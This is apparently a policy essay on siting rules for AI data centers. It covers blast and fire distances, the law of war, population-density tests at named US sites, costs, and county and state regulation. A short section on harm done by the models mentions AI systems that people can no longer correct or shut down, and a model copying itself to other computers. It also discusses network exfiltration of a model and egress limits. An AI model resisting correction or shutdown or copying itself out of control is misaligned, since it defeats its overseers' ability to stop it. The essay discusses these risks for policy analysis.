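The table compares the events that a siting rule could assume. The distances are rough, and the quantities are hypothetical.

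| Event | What harms the neighbors | Approximate reach | Does distance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike with 1,000 pounds of explosive | Blast and fragments | 400 feet for blast, 1,250 feet for fragments | Yes, and a short distance is enough |
| Strike on 100 tons of stored natural gas | Exploding vapor | Half a mile | Yes |
| Strike on an on-site reactor | Radioactive material | Tens of miles if the containment fails | Partly |
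| Nuclear strike of 100 kilotons | Blast, heat and fallout | 5.5 miles for blast, much more for fallout | Partly |
| Accidental battery or diesel fire | Heat and toxic smoke | Hundreds of feet for heat, more for smoke | Yes |
| Loss of power to a region | Failure of everything that needs electricity | The whole affected grid | No |

The 400 feet comes from the military's quantity-distance formula, which multiplies the cube root of the explosive's weight in pounds by a constant, K. A standard American 2,000-pound bomb holds roughly 1,000 pounds of explosive, and most of the rest is steel. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, and K for houses is 40. At 400 feet the blast would do damage costing about 5 per cent of a house's value.

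The warhead of a Shahed 136, the type of drone that Iran used in the Gulf, is usually estimated at about 110 pounds. If it is counted as bare explosive, munitions siting rules would require only about 190 feet between it and a home. A 1,000-pound charge exploding at the near edge of the proposed site in Lowndes County, Alabama, would do damage to the closest home, less than 300 feet away, costing at least 10 per cent of the house's value.

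The military's minimum distance for fragments is longer, at 1,250 feet for this quantity. Adding 1,000 feet in case the weapon misses gives a buffer of 2,250 feet, still less than half a mile. In a suburb with 5,000 people per square mile, about 90 people live within 400 feet of a given point and about 2,850 within 2,250 feet. A buffer against a conventional strike is therefore worth having, but it is far smaller than the distances around a reactor and does not require a site in the desert.

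The buffer is small because the building adds little to the explosion. A bomb that hits a munitions store can set off everything inside, while one that hits a data center destroys the computers and may start a fire. But an inspector can't add up the explosive in advance, because the enemy chooses the weight. The regulator would have to assume a weapon of some size, as the Atomic Energy Commission assumed a broken pipe for reactors. The distance grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so even a badly wrong guess would change it fairly little.

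The power supply can be more dangerous than the computers. Hendrycks and colleagues list the power plants that serve data centers as possible targets, and some of these plants may be on the same site. A gas plant fed by a pipeline stores little fuel, but if it keeps a reserve of liquefied gas, that reserve could explode. The Environmental Protection Agency's worst-case method assumes that a tenth of the energy in the vapor goes into the blast. Natural gas holds about ten times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so each pound of gas counts as roughly a pound of TNT. The blast from 100 tons of gas would fall to 1 psi at about 2,500 feet.

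Diesel for backup generators is much less likely to explode, but a site can store a lot of it. Generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site with a two-day reserve would store about 336,000 gallons. HSE once allowed 185 meters (600 feet) for a petrol tank fire at Buncefield. That distance should be enough for the heat of a diesel fire, although the smoke would travel farther.

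An on-site reactor would raise all the issues of reactor siting. The 1962 distances assume that the containment holds, but a strike could break it. If all the iodine-131 in the building's air escaped at once, the formula would give even a reactor of 150 thermal megawatts a low population zone of more than 50 miles. The formula isn't reliable at such distances, and fuels that hold their radioactive material better would release less. But anyone who puts a reactor next to a likely military target still has to consider a strike that breaks the containment, which the usual reference accident leaves out.

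The same cube-root formula gives a rough distance for a nuclear strike. A 100-kiloton weapon is equivalent to 200 million pounds of TNT, so a K of 50 gives about 5.5 miles. Homes 10 miles away would mostly survive the blast, but a weapon that exploded at ground level would also spread fallout for tens or hundreds of miles downwind. A state willing to use nuclear weapons would probably have other targets, including some in cities, so moving data centers would protect people only in an unusually limited war. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include a nuclear strike on a data center in their escalation ladder, although its top step, broader hostilities, could lead to one.

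Accidental fires are probably the most likely event on the list, though the least dramatic. Lithium-ion batteries can overheat, ignite the batteries next to them and give off toxic gases. In January 2025 a fire at a large grid battery in Moss Landing, California, led the authorities to evacuate more than a thousand people. That September a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline. Existing siting methods could protect neighbors from such fires but would not have prevented the outage in South Korea. Regulators could set the distance by the quantity of batteries, as they do for explosives, or by the chance that toxic gas reaches a given house, as they do for a chlorine tank.

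Keeping data centers away from homes would not protect people from a blackout, because the harm spreads through the power grid. An attack on a power plant that serves both a data center and a city cuts off both, even if the data center is far from the city. Data centers can also disturb the grid without any attack. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, suddenly leaving the grid with about 1,500 megawatts of excess generation. Operators kept the system stable. Giving a data center its own power plant would reduce this danger to the region but bring fuel or a reactor onto the site.

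### Harm done by the models

Many people, including Hendrycks and colleagues, worry most that somebody will misuse an advanced AI model or that its developers will lose control of it, and the table includes neither kind of event. Hendrycks and colleagues describe terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down.

A siting rule works only if the harm shrinks with distance, as it does with a toxic cloud. A computer virus written with the help of a model in Alabama can do as much damage in Singapore as in Alabama, and so can a disease that spreads from person to person. Putting the data center farther from people would not protect them from either.

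A thief could also copy a model over the network, wherever the data center is. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) and each takes up one byte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the whole model would take about 13 minutes. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, it would take about three months, which gives the operator time to notice. This limit serves the same purpose as a tight containment building at a reactor. It wouldn't stop misuse, because a dangerous set of instructions may be only a few pages long.

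Distance could still help if a government had to destroy a data center to stop a model that was out of control. Fewer people would die at a remote site, so the government might act sooner. But destroying the building would achieve little if the model was already running elsewhere, for example because it had copied itself to other computers or somebody had stolen it.

Where distance offers no protection, a regulator can limit only the size of the harm or its probability. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A more remote test site would not have protected anyone from that. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments racing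 each other might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system.

### Article 58 and military objectives

The existing rule closest to the proposal is in the law of war. Article 58(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires the parties to a conflict, "to the maximum extent feasible", to "avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas". The aim is to protect their own civilians from the effects of enemy attacks. The article sets no distance or population figure.

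Queguiner (2006), writing in the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that the duty in Article 58(b) covers the placement of fixed objectives in peacetime as well as in war. His examples are barracks or a munitions depot in the middle of a housing complex. The article is therefore a kind of siting rule, since a government can't move such a building once fighting starts.

The treaty binds about 175 states, including China. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Queguiner and others argue that the duty is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war also covers feasible precautions to protect civilians from enemy attacks. In the rivalry Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, China would therefore have a treaty obligation, while the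 United States would have a customary one whose content is easier to dispute.

The duty applies only to military objectives. Under Article 52, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to data centers. One that processes military intelligence or runs AI systems for current operations would qualify, but one that stores personnel records for park rangers would not, even if the army ran the parks. A contract between the cloud company and the military is not enough, because the building itself must serve the military or be almost certain to do so.

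Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the centers' role in supporting the enemy. Just Security points out that an attacker has to determine whether the centers have such a role before attacking. Its analysis and *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) both conclude that the public evidence does not show whether the strikes were lawful.

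This test fits the MAIM proposal badly. Just Security argues that a data center does not become a military objective in a conflict merely because it trained an AI model beforehand. Training a general-purpose model in peacetime might give a data center's owner a great military advantage, but the law excludes hypothetical or speculative advantages. The data center that rivals would most want to sabotage could therefore fall outside Article 58(b), at least until the armed forces were clearly going to use it. A government could allow it in the middle of a city and still comply with the treaty.

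Article 51(7) also forbids using civilians to shield a military objective, which Queguiner says can include deliberately placing the objective in a civilian area. The ban is absolute, and individuals can be prosecuted for breaking it, whereas breaching Article 58 carries no individual criminal liability. To prove shielding, a prosecutor would have to show that an official chose the city to deter an attack, and officials may also choose cities for their workers, customers and power lines.

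Queguiner argues that "to the maximum extent feasible" creates a legal duty, not just a recommendation. But several governments have interpreted feasibility to include military considerations, and Switzerland and Austria made their acceptance subject to the needs of national defense. Switzerland objected that its people, economy and likely battlefields were all in the same valleys. A government could make a similar argument about data centers that need fast connections to users in a city.

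Nuclear plants have a stricter rule, which matters if companies build data centers beside them. Article 56 forbids attacks on a nuclear power station, and on military objectives near it, if they could release radioactive material and cause severe civilian losses. It also requires the parties to try to avoid putting military objectives near such plants. The protection ends if the plant supplies power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. A reactor that mainly powers a military data center could meet the first condition. Lasley (2025) examines how nuclear facilities could lose their protection when a state combines them with cyber capabilities, and what that state owes its civilians.

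Governments can move military work out of a data center without moving the building, which they can't do with barracks or munitions depots. Just Security suggests keeping military computing out of data centers that serve civilians, putting it in separate buildings, or at least not mixing it with critical services such as health care and banking. Amazon already makes self-contained data centers that the Defense Department can set up in places with little infrastructure.

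McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care against the computer*, also recommend separation where possible but expect it to be hard, since armies and civilians use many of the same cables and systems. An army could also move its software into a city data center overnight, and the people living nearby might not learn that the building had become a target until someone attacked it.

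## What a siting rule for AI data centers could say

The draft rule in the table is an invented example that no government has proposed. It combines parts of the American reactor and explosives rules, and a regulator would have to justify every number in it. The reference event is a conventional military strike, because even a short distance protects people from one.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
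| Coverage | Any new data center with an electrical capacity of 100 megawatts or more. Sites within 10 miles of each other count as one if they share an owner or a main customer. |
| Reference event | 1,000 pounds of explosive landing up to 1,000 feet from any building on the site, or the worst fire or explosion that the site's own fuel and batteries could cause. |
| Distance | No homes, schools or hospitals within 2,250 feet of the buildings, or farther if the stored fuel requires it. |
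| Density | No more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any distance out to 4,500 feet. No center of more than 25,000 residents within 3,000 feet. |
| Exception | The regulator may waive the density limits, but not the 2,250 feet, if the site's benefits outweigh the added risk. |

The density limits use two multipliers from the reactor rules. The radius of the density test is twice 2,250 feet, or 4,500 feet, and the distance to a population center is one and one-third times 2,250 feet, or 3,000 feet. About 1,140 people could live within 4,500 feet, all of them in the outer ring.

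### Which data centers the rule would cover

A regulator could define the covered sites by their electrical power, the number of chips installed, or the kind of model companies train there.

Power is the easiest measure to check. Utilities meter it, and big sites need cooling equipment that is hard to hide. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes how the institute estimates a site's capacity from satellite images, permits and hardware specifications. A power threshold also applies whatever a site's computers are doing, so an operator can't escape the rule by changing the workload. But it would cover large data centers that only store photographs or run payroll software.

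A company could still split a 300-megawatt project into four 75-megawatt sites, so the draft adds up the power of nearby sites that share an owner or main customer. Counting only sites with the same owner would miss some related sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), SoftBank will own the hardware at two sites in OpenAI's Stargate building program and Oracle will own it at the others, but all of them will run OpenAI's work. Adding up every data center in an area would combine too many sites, because 90 per cent of American data centers are within five miles of another one, as Telecompetitor reports.

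Splitting a data center into smaller sites can be a way to evade the rule, but it may also reduce risk. Explosives rules count well-separated stores individually, and four small data centers may likewise be less attractive targets than one big one. But if all four are in suburbs, four neighborhoods are next to a possible target instead of one.

A rule based on the number of chips would measure AI capacity more directly and exempt most ordinary data centers. Epoch AI estimates that in March 2026 the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had computing power equal to 250,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a power capacity of 300 megawatts. At that ratio, 100 megawatts corresponds to about 83,000 H100s. But an inspector would have to go inside to count the chips, and a company can install more after the site is approved, just as a depot can take in more explosives.

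The third option, which covers sites that train a named class of model, best fits the fear behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because rivals would attack a site for what it was training. It is also the easiest to evade. The same chips can train a model or answer users' questions, so a company could build a data center in a city to serve users and then quickly switch it to training.

Training also doesn't need one large site. According to a 2024 report by IFP, a technology policy think tank, Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on 55,000 of its own chips in several data centers. Links between distant campuses are slower, and a delay in one part of a training run holds up the rest. But IFP found several large companies investing heavily in networks to overcome this.

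A company can also train for longer on fewer chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days, and IFP estimates that runs of up to about 14 months can make sense; beyond that, a developer would do better to wait for newer hardware. A run that takes 95 days at 100 megawatts would take 14 months at about 23 megawatts. GPT-4 reportedly needed about 30 megawatts, so the draft rule would not have covered its training site.

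| Threshold | Splitting the site | Changing the workload overnight | Training across several sites | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Works if the regulator counts sites separately | Makes no difference | Works if each site is below the limit | Utility records, permits, satellite images |
| Installed chips | Works if the regulator counts sites separately | Makes no difference | Works if each site is below the limit | Counting inside the building |
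| Training a named class of model | Makes no difference if the rule covers every site in the run | Works until somebody notices | Makes no difference if the rule covers every site in the run | Company records and monitoring of the computers |

The best threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to protect neighbors from an attack on a building, training a model across several sites matters little, because people near a small site face only the danger from that site. If it is meant to keep the training of certain models away from cities, a power threshold misses sites that fall below it. For the second purpose, a government could limit what each data center may train, much as explosives rules limit how much a building may hold. An operator could comply within hours by moving the work, but could break the limit just as quickly.

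### How much land the buffer takes

The 2,250 feet is the military's fragment distance plus an allowance for a miss. The regulator would measure it from the outer walls of the buildings that contain chips, cooling or power equipment.

If these buildings formed a square of 400 acres, they and all the land within 2,250 feet would cover about 1,630 acres. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* describes a $25 billion development on 1,200 acres in Shackelford County, Texas. The developer of a campus that size, with its buildings in the middle, would need to control about 430 more acres. At the $2,200 per acre the American military has paid on average to restrict building near its bases, this would cost about $1 million. At $50,000 per acre it would cost $21.5 million, less than a thousandth of the development's cost.

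The draft gives no credit for thicker walls or air defenses. Engineers can test a wall against a particular bomb, but an enemy chooses the weapon, possibly decades after the building opens. The operator does control how much fuel and how many batteries are on site, however, and could shorten the distance required for them by storing less or separating the tanks.

### Two reactor tests applied to four places

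The reactor rules reach much farther than the draft. They limit population density out to 20 miles and set a minimum distance from any center of more than about 25,000 residents. The table applies both tests to four American places with large data centers, using census figures. The densities are approximate because census areas are not circles.

| Place | Population | 500 people per square mile out to 20 miles | Distance from a center of more than 25,000 |
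|---|---|---|---|
| Ashburn, Virginia | 46,349 in Ashburn; about 2,645 per square mile in the wider area | Fails | Fails: the site is inside one |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 1,037,125 in the urban area; about 2,110 per square mile | Fails | Fails: the site is inside one |
| Abilene, Texas (edge of the city) | 125,182 in the city; 1,174 per square mile | Passes at 20 miles; may narrowly fail close in | Fails unless the required distance is short |
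| Richland Parish, Louisiana | 20,043; about 36 per square mile | Passes | Passes |

Ashburn, near Washington, D.C., has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. Under the reactor guide, no more than 39,000 people should live within 5 miles of a site, and Ashburn alone has more than that. The wider Ashburn and Dulles Airport area has 162,320 people on about 61 square miles, according to Census Reporter, which is more than five times the density the limit allows.

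Ashburn would easily have passed a population-based siting rule in 1990, when it had 2,128 residents. City Population's *Ashburn* lists 25,279 residents in 2000 and 46,349 in 2020, nearly 22 times the 1990 figure. A rule that counts people only when a site is approved and for about five years afterwards would have kept the first data centers away from very few people.

Ashburn is also an unincorporated area that the Census Bureau defines for statistics, so a rule that protected only incorporated cities would not have covered it. The reactor regulations avoid this problem because they don't depend on city limits.

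No site in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models, would pass. The guide allows 628,000 people within 20 miles, while Census Reporter's *Memphis, TN--MS--AR Urban Area* lists more than a million people on 491 square miles. If that area were a circle with its people spread evenly, a site would have to be at least about 17 miles from the middle to pass. It would have to be about 32.5 miles from the middle, or 20 miles beyond the circle's edge, before the test counted none of those people.

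The two tests disagree at Abilene. The metropolitan area has about 177,000 people, and even if all of them lived within 20 miles of the data center, the average density there would be only 140 people per square mile. At shorter distances, the result depends on where the site is. The Census Bureau's *QuickFacts* gives the city 106.67 square miles of land. If the city were a circle with its population spread evenly, a site on the edge would have about 565 people per square mile within 1 mile, about 500 within 4 miles and fewer beyond that. The NRC rules out only sites "well in excess" of 500, so this site could still be acceptable. Cities also thin out toward the edge, which would lower these densities.

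The population center test gives no such leeway, because a site at the edge of Abilene is beside a center of 125,000. Under the 1962 method, a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts would have had to be 13.7 miles from such a center. A data center has no low population zone from which to calculate a distance, so the regulator has to choose one on another basis. If it used the draft rule's 3,000 feet, the site would have to be just over half a mile from the built-up area.

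The two tests can also disagree the other way. A data center in the middle of an isolated town of 20,000 passes the population center test because the town is too small to count as a population center, but it fails the density test, which would require the site to be about 3.6 miles away. Neither test is always stricter, so a rule needs both to protect small towns and keep sites off the edges of larger ones.

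A site almost anywhere in Richland Parish, where Meta is building a very large data center, would pass both tests. The parish has fewer than 25,000 people, and according to Population Review's *Richland Parish, Louisiana Population 2026* (2026), the number has been falling. The nearest larger city, Monroe, is in neighboring Ouachita Parish, which had 263 people per square mile in 2020, according to the Census Bureau. Even a 20-mile circle with Ouachita's density throughout would pass. A site in the middle of one of Richland's small towns could still fail, because the limit within one mile is about 1,600 people.

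### What remoteness costs

The buffer in the draft rule would cost little, but the 20-mile test could push a data center much farther from a city. The next table estimates the cost of moving a 1,000-megawatt campus 30 miles. It uses assumed round-number prices and converts construction costs to yearly costs at 8 per cent.

| Item | Assumption | Up-front cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Two 30-mile lines at $3 million per mile | $180 million | $14 million |
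| Electricity lost in the lines | 6.3 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour | None | $3 million |
| Fiber-optic cable | Two 30-mile routes at $100,000 per mile | $6 million | $0.5 million |
| Construction workers | 5,000 people for two years, at $30,000 extra each per year | $300 million | $24 million |
| Permanent staff | 300 people at $20,000 extra each per year | None | $6 million |
| Total | | $486 million | $48 million |

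The full Stargate plan calls for $500 billion and 10,000 megawatts, or about $50 billion for a 1,000-megawatt campus, so the extra up-front cost is about 1 per cent of the project. A campus running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If electricity at the remote site were $5.50 per megawatt-hour cheaper, the savings would cancel the whole extra yearly cost.

Delay matters far more than any item in the table. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, a finished $50 billion campus that stands idle costs about $11 million a day, so less than five days of delay would cost as much as being remote does in a year. A sensible company wouldn't buy the chips before it had power, but it would still lose whatever the chips could have earned.

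rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a proposal for federal areas with fast permits for AI data centers, says that a new American transmission line takes ten years on average. Transformers take one to two years to arrive, and the world's largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Data centers themselves go up much faster. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

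A rule would therefore be cheap if it let companies choose among remote sites that already have power, but it could cost billions of dollars if it forced a company to give up a powered site and wait for a new line. The company could avoid the wait by building its own gas plant, as IFP recommends for the near term, but any fuel stored on site could lengthen the buffer.

### Training, serving users and distance

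Training a model involves no users, so a training site can be far from everyone. But the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so they work best close together.

Distance between a data center and its users adds a delay, called latency. Light travels through glass fiber at about 125,000 miles per second, so every 100 miles adds at least 1.6 milliseconds to a round trip, or about 2.4 milliseconds if the cable route is 50% longer than a straight line.

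| Distance from the user (miles) | Shortest possible round trip (milliseconds) | Round trip if the route is 50 per cent longer (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 300 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 72 |

Network equipment adds a little more delay. A chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, so few users would notice another 24 milliseconds. Once the answer starts, the words arrive as quickly as they would from a nearby data center. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, where people often reply within about 200 milliseconds. It also adds up when an AI system makes many requests one after another. With 200 requests to a data center 1,000 miles away, the user waits almost five seconds longer.

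Some ordinary computing is much more sensitive to distance than AI is. A bank's database may have to wait for a second copy to confirm each change, which is one reason Amazon keeps the data centers in a region close together.

Keeping an AI data center 30 miles from a city adds less than a millisecond of delay, so none of this is a strong argument against doing so, though it would be an argument against a rule that sent every data center to a few remote states. The draft rule treats training and serving users alike, because a company could otherwise get a city site approved for serving users and later use it for training.

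### Companies are already moving to the countryside

Even without a siting rule, most new American data centers are planned for rural areas. Pew Research Center's *Most planned data centers in the U.S. are in rural areas* (2026) found that 67 per cent of planned data centers were rural, compared with 13 per cent of those already operating. The planned group includes land that developers have bought but may never build on, so the rural share of data centers that are eventually built could differ.

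Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* says power availability, not latency, is now the main factor in choosing a site. Cheaper land helps too. The five Stargate sites OpenAI announced in 2025 include Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and a former car factory in Lordstown, Ohio.

A density rule would therefore put little burden on most developers, but it would not change much. It would not apply to the operating sites, 87 per cent of which are urban. Telecompetitor reports that 38 per cent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and that counting planned ones raises the share only to 42 per cent.

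A rural data center can also be close to homes, because the Census Bureau counts almost everything outside towns of about 5,000 people as rural. The proposed site in thinly populated Lowndes County, Alabama, would probably pass both reactor tests, but it would fail the draft's 2,250-foot buffer because the closest home is less than 100 yards away. A short, fixed buffer would thus affect more new projects than a limit on density across 20 miles, and it would protect the people closest to the buildings.

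### An exception for sites with large benefits

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations lets a reactor developer justify a densely populated site by comparing societal risks with societal benefits. A data center rule might need a similar provision for sites such as retiring coal plants. The Special Compute Zones proposal counts 74 American coal plants, with 35,000 megawatts of capacity, due to retire by the end of 2029. Their sites already have power lines that would otherwise take years to build, but some are next to towns and would fail the density limits.

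The regulator would have to estimate the chance that an enemy attacks a particular building, which can't be done from accident records. It could instead calculate how likely an attack would have to be to justify the cost of extra distance. Suppose a strike that missed a suburban data center would kill 20 people, and the regulator values preventing each death at $10 million, for a total of $200 million. Moving the campus 30 miles at $48 million a year would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a strike were above 24 per cent a year. Buying 430 more acres for the buffer at $50,000 an acre would cost $1.7 million a year, so the threshold would be just under 1 per cent a year.

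A 1 per cent yearly chance is probably too high for most American sites in peacetime, though it would have been far too low for Amazon's sites in the Gulf in early 2026. A developer could therefore often use these figures to argue successfully even against the buffer, which is a reason to make it a fixed requirement. The calculation also leaves out injuries, fires and the more frequent battery and fuel accidents, and the buffer would protect people from these too.

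Another difficulty is that almost any risk to a neighborhood looks small beside the benefits of a $50 billion project. A fairer comparison would count only the crowded site's advantages over the best available site that meets the rule. If the alternative could open at the same time with power at the same price, those advantages might be worth a few million dollars. In its guide, the NRC already asks for a similar comparison when a reactor site is somewhat too crowded.

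### Where the comparison with reactors holds and fails

Like reactors, data centers are large, expensive and immovable, and houses can fill in around them, as Ashburn's growth shows. Distance also protects neighbors without requiring anyone to trust the operator's claims, which is useful for a new kind of facility with little history of accidents. As with reactors in 1996, a preference for remote sites would cost little, in this case because most developers already choose rural land.

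The comparison fails on the most important point, how the danger grows with size. Epoch AI expects the Abilene site to grow from 300 to 1,200 megawatts. Under the 1962 method, a reactor that quadrupled in power would need about 2.5 times the distance, because it would hold four times the iodine. The blast from a 1,000-pound charge at the data center would reach equally far at either size.

Some on-site hazards grow with power. With a two-day diesel reserve, a 300-megawatt data center would store about a million gallons, and a 1,200-megawatt one about four million. But the regulator can measure the fuel directly, and an equally large site that gets its power another way could store almost none. Megawatts are useful for deciding which sites the regulator should look at, but a poor basis for setting the distance.

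Reactor regulators have a better measure. In 2026 the NRC proposed a separate licensing route for very small reactors. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, each could contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and a person at the site boundary could receive no more than 1 rem in an accident. The fuel limit caps the amount of material that could escape, whatever the operator does with the reactor. Data centers have no similar limit, because the number of chips doesn't cap the harm that a model trained on them could do.

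The danger from the models can grow while the buildings stay the same. IFP estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 100 megawatts to train today would take about 11 megawatts two years later, with the same chips and training time. A power threshold would then miss sites that could train models as capable as those that prompted the rule. Lowering the threshold would cover many more sites, but distance would still not protect anyone from what the models do elsewhere.

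A larger site might be a more tempting target, so the chance of an attack could grow with megawatts even though the size of the blast does not. A risk-based rule could account for this by requiring more distance for larger sites, but it would need an estimate of how size affects an enemy's choice of targets. A small data center that runs a military system could be a more likely target than a huge one that helps students with homework.

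## Who could impose and enforce siting rules on AI data centers

A commercial reactor in the United States needs a license from the NRC to operate, and the NRC can refuse one because of the reactor's proposed location. Data centers need no such license, so no federal agency has a routine chance to reject a site. The federal approvals developers need mostly concern electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* lists permits for certain types of power plant, new gas pipelines and construction on federal land.

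Congress could try to create a license for data centers. But states and local governments have historically regulated them, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 report on Congress's constitutional powers in this area. *Some lawmakers wants to rein in data centers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that nobody has tested how far federal authority over data centers extends, and that misjudging its limits could lead to complicated lawsuits. Until Congress acts, a government that wants a distance rule would have to add it to an approval that developers already need, such as zoning, a state permit, a grid connection or a federal lease.

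### County zoning and setbacks

American counties and cities decide what can be built on most private land. Many now require a minimum distance, called a setback, between a data center and the edge of its property.

Henry County, Virginia, adopted an unusually strict ordinance in August 2026, according to Cardinal News' *Stricter data center regulations approved in Henry County* (2026). Data centers may go only in a special zoning district, and the county has not yet put any land in it. A developer must get the land rezoned, get a special use permit, go through three public hearings and pay for six studies, including ones on noise and emergency power. The county's elected supervisors can refuse to rezone the land, which gives them much the same power over a data center's site as the NRC has over a reactor's. The buildings must be at least 1,000 feet from the side and rear boundaries if the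 neighboring land is not industrial, and 500 feet if it is.

Most setbacks are shorter. Fairfax County, in the Washington suburbs, requires 200 feet between a data center and a residential lot, according to the Gazette Leader's *Despite dissent in ranks, Fairfax data center update wins passage*. Generators and other outdoor equipment must be 300 feet away unless the building stands between them and the lot. In April 2026 Glynn County, Georgia, was considering a 50-foot setback, although The Current's *Glynn County to vote on zoning* (2026) says 200 to 500 feet is usually recommended.

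These rules mostly deal with everyday nuisances. Fairfax County's *Board of Supervisors Approves New Data Center Zoning Ordinance Amendment* (2024) lists noise, building design and closeness to homes as the concerns behind its ordinance, and Henry County requires noise tests every year. In open air, the sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles:

**level at d feet = level at 50 feet − 20 × log₁₀(d ÷ 50)**

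The table uses a hypothetical noise level of 80 decibels at 50 feet for cooling equipment. The last column applies the military's quantity-distance method to 1,000 pounds of explosive, the weight in the invented draft rule.

| Distance (feet) | Where it comes from | Noise (decibels) | Blast damage to a house at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Glynn County, Georgia (draft) | 80 | Total destruction |
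| 200 | Fairfax County, Virginia | 68 | 20 to 50 per cent of its value |
| 500 | Jefferson County, Missouri (beside denser housing) | 60 | About 5 per cent of its value |
| 1,000 | Henry County, Virginia | 54 | Mostly broken glass |
| 2,250 | The invented draft rule | 47 | Little, apart from some broken glass |

Henry County's setback was written with noise in mind, but it would also protect neighbors from most of the blast. It would be too short to protect them from fragments, for which the military requires 1,250 feet.

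A county can reasonably shorten a noise setback if the company installs quieter fans, but quieter fans don't protect neighbors from a fire or an explosion. Fairfax allows shorter setbacks by special exception. *Zoning & Land Use*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes developers asking zoning boards for exemptions, arguing that the ordinary rules would cause them financial hardship.

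Local governments can also take population into account, as Jefferson County's rule did. It required a 500-foot setback only beside homes built more densely than one per two acres, which is 320 homes per square mile, or about 800 people at 2.5 per home. According to Leader Publications, Commissioner Chris Moenster proposed a simpler rule because people in sparsely populated areas "deserve the same protection under the law". A limit on individual risk would support his proposal, while a limit on societal risk would justify the longer setback beside denser housing.

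Some counties' rules make it harder to build data centers in remote areas. Weld County, Colorado, and Prince William County, Virginia, bar them from agricultural zones. Protecting farmland is a legitimate aim, but these bans can push data centers into industrial districts closer to where people live.

A developer can also go to a county with looser rules. An official in Linn County, Iowa, which created a special data center district, acknowledged this possibility in the Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval*. In June 2026 the commissioners of DeKalb County, Georgia, rejected the county's proposed rules, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment*.

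### What states can do

A state can set one minimum distance for all its counties or stop counties from setting their own. A recent West Virginia law forbids local governments from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). Thirty-eight states offer data centers tax incentives, and a legislature could make a minimum distance a condition of receiving them.

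Some states already have boards that approve sites for large power plants. A legislature could give such a board authority over data centers too, with published limits on distance and population. The board could then refuse to approve a site, much as the NRC can for reactors.

New York has gone furthest in stopping construction. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, half the threshold in the draft rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* says the order also covers expansions. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the state finishes studying data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). After the study, the state could use the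 same permits to enforce distance rules.

A distance rule would have to cover cases that the order leaves out. The order does not cover local permits, and it exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Exempting a university makes sense if the worry is commercial growth, but a battery fire at its data center would endanger neighbors as much as one at a company's site.

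A state rule aimed only at data centers would probably face lawsuits. The law firm WilmerHale calls litigation over uniquely burdensome state rules a "sure bet" in *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026). A moratorium is harder to defend than a setback, which still lets the developer build somewhere. Henry County's attorney advised against a moratorium because the county would have to explain to a court why it would not even accept applications.

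### The Texas pause

Texas used its control over the grid to hold up hundreds of projects, mainly out of concern for the electricity supply. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay for the power equipment they needed. He also promised to seek laws on setbacks and noise (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026).

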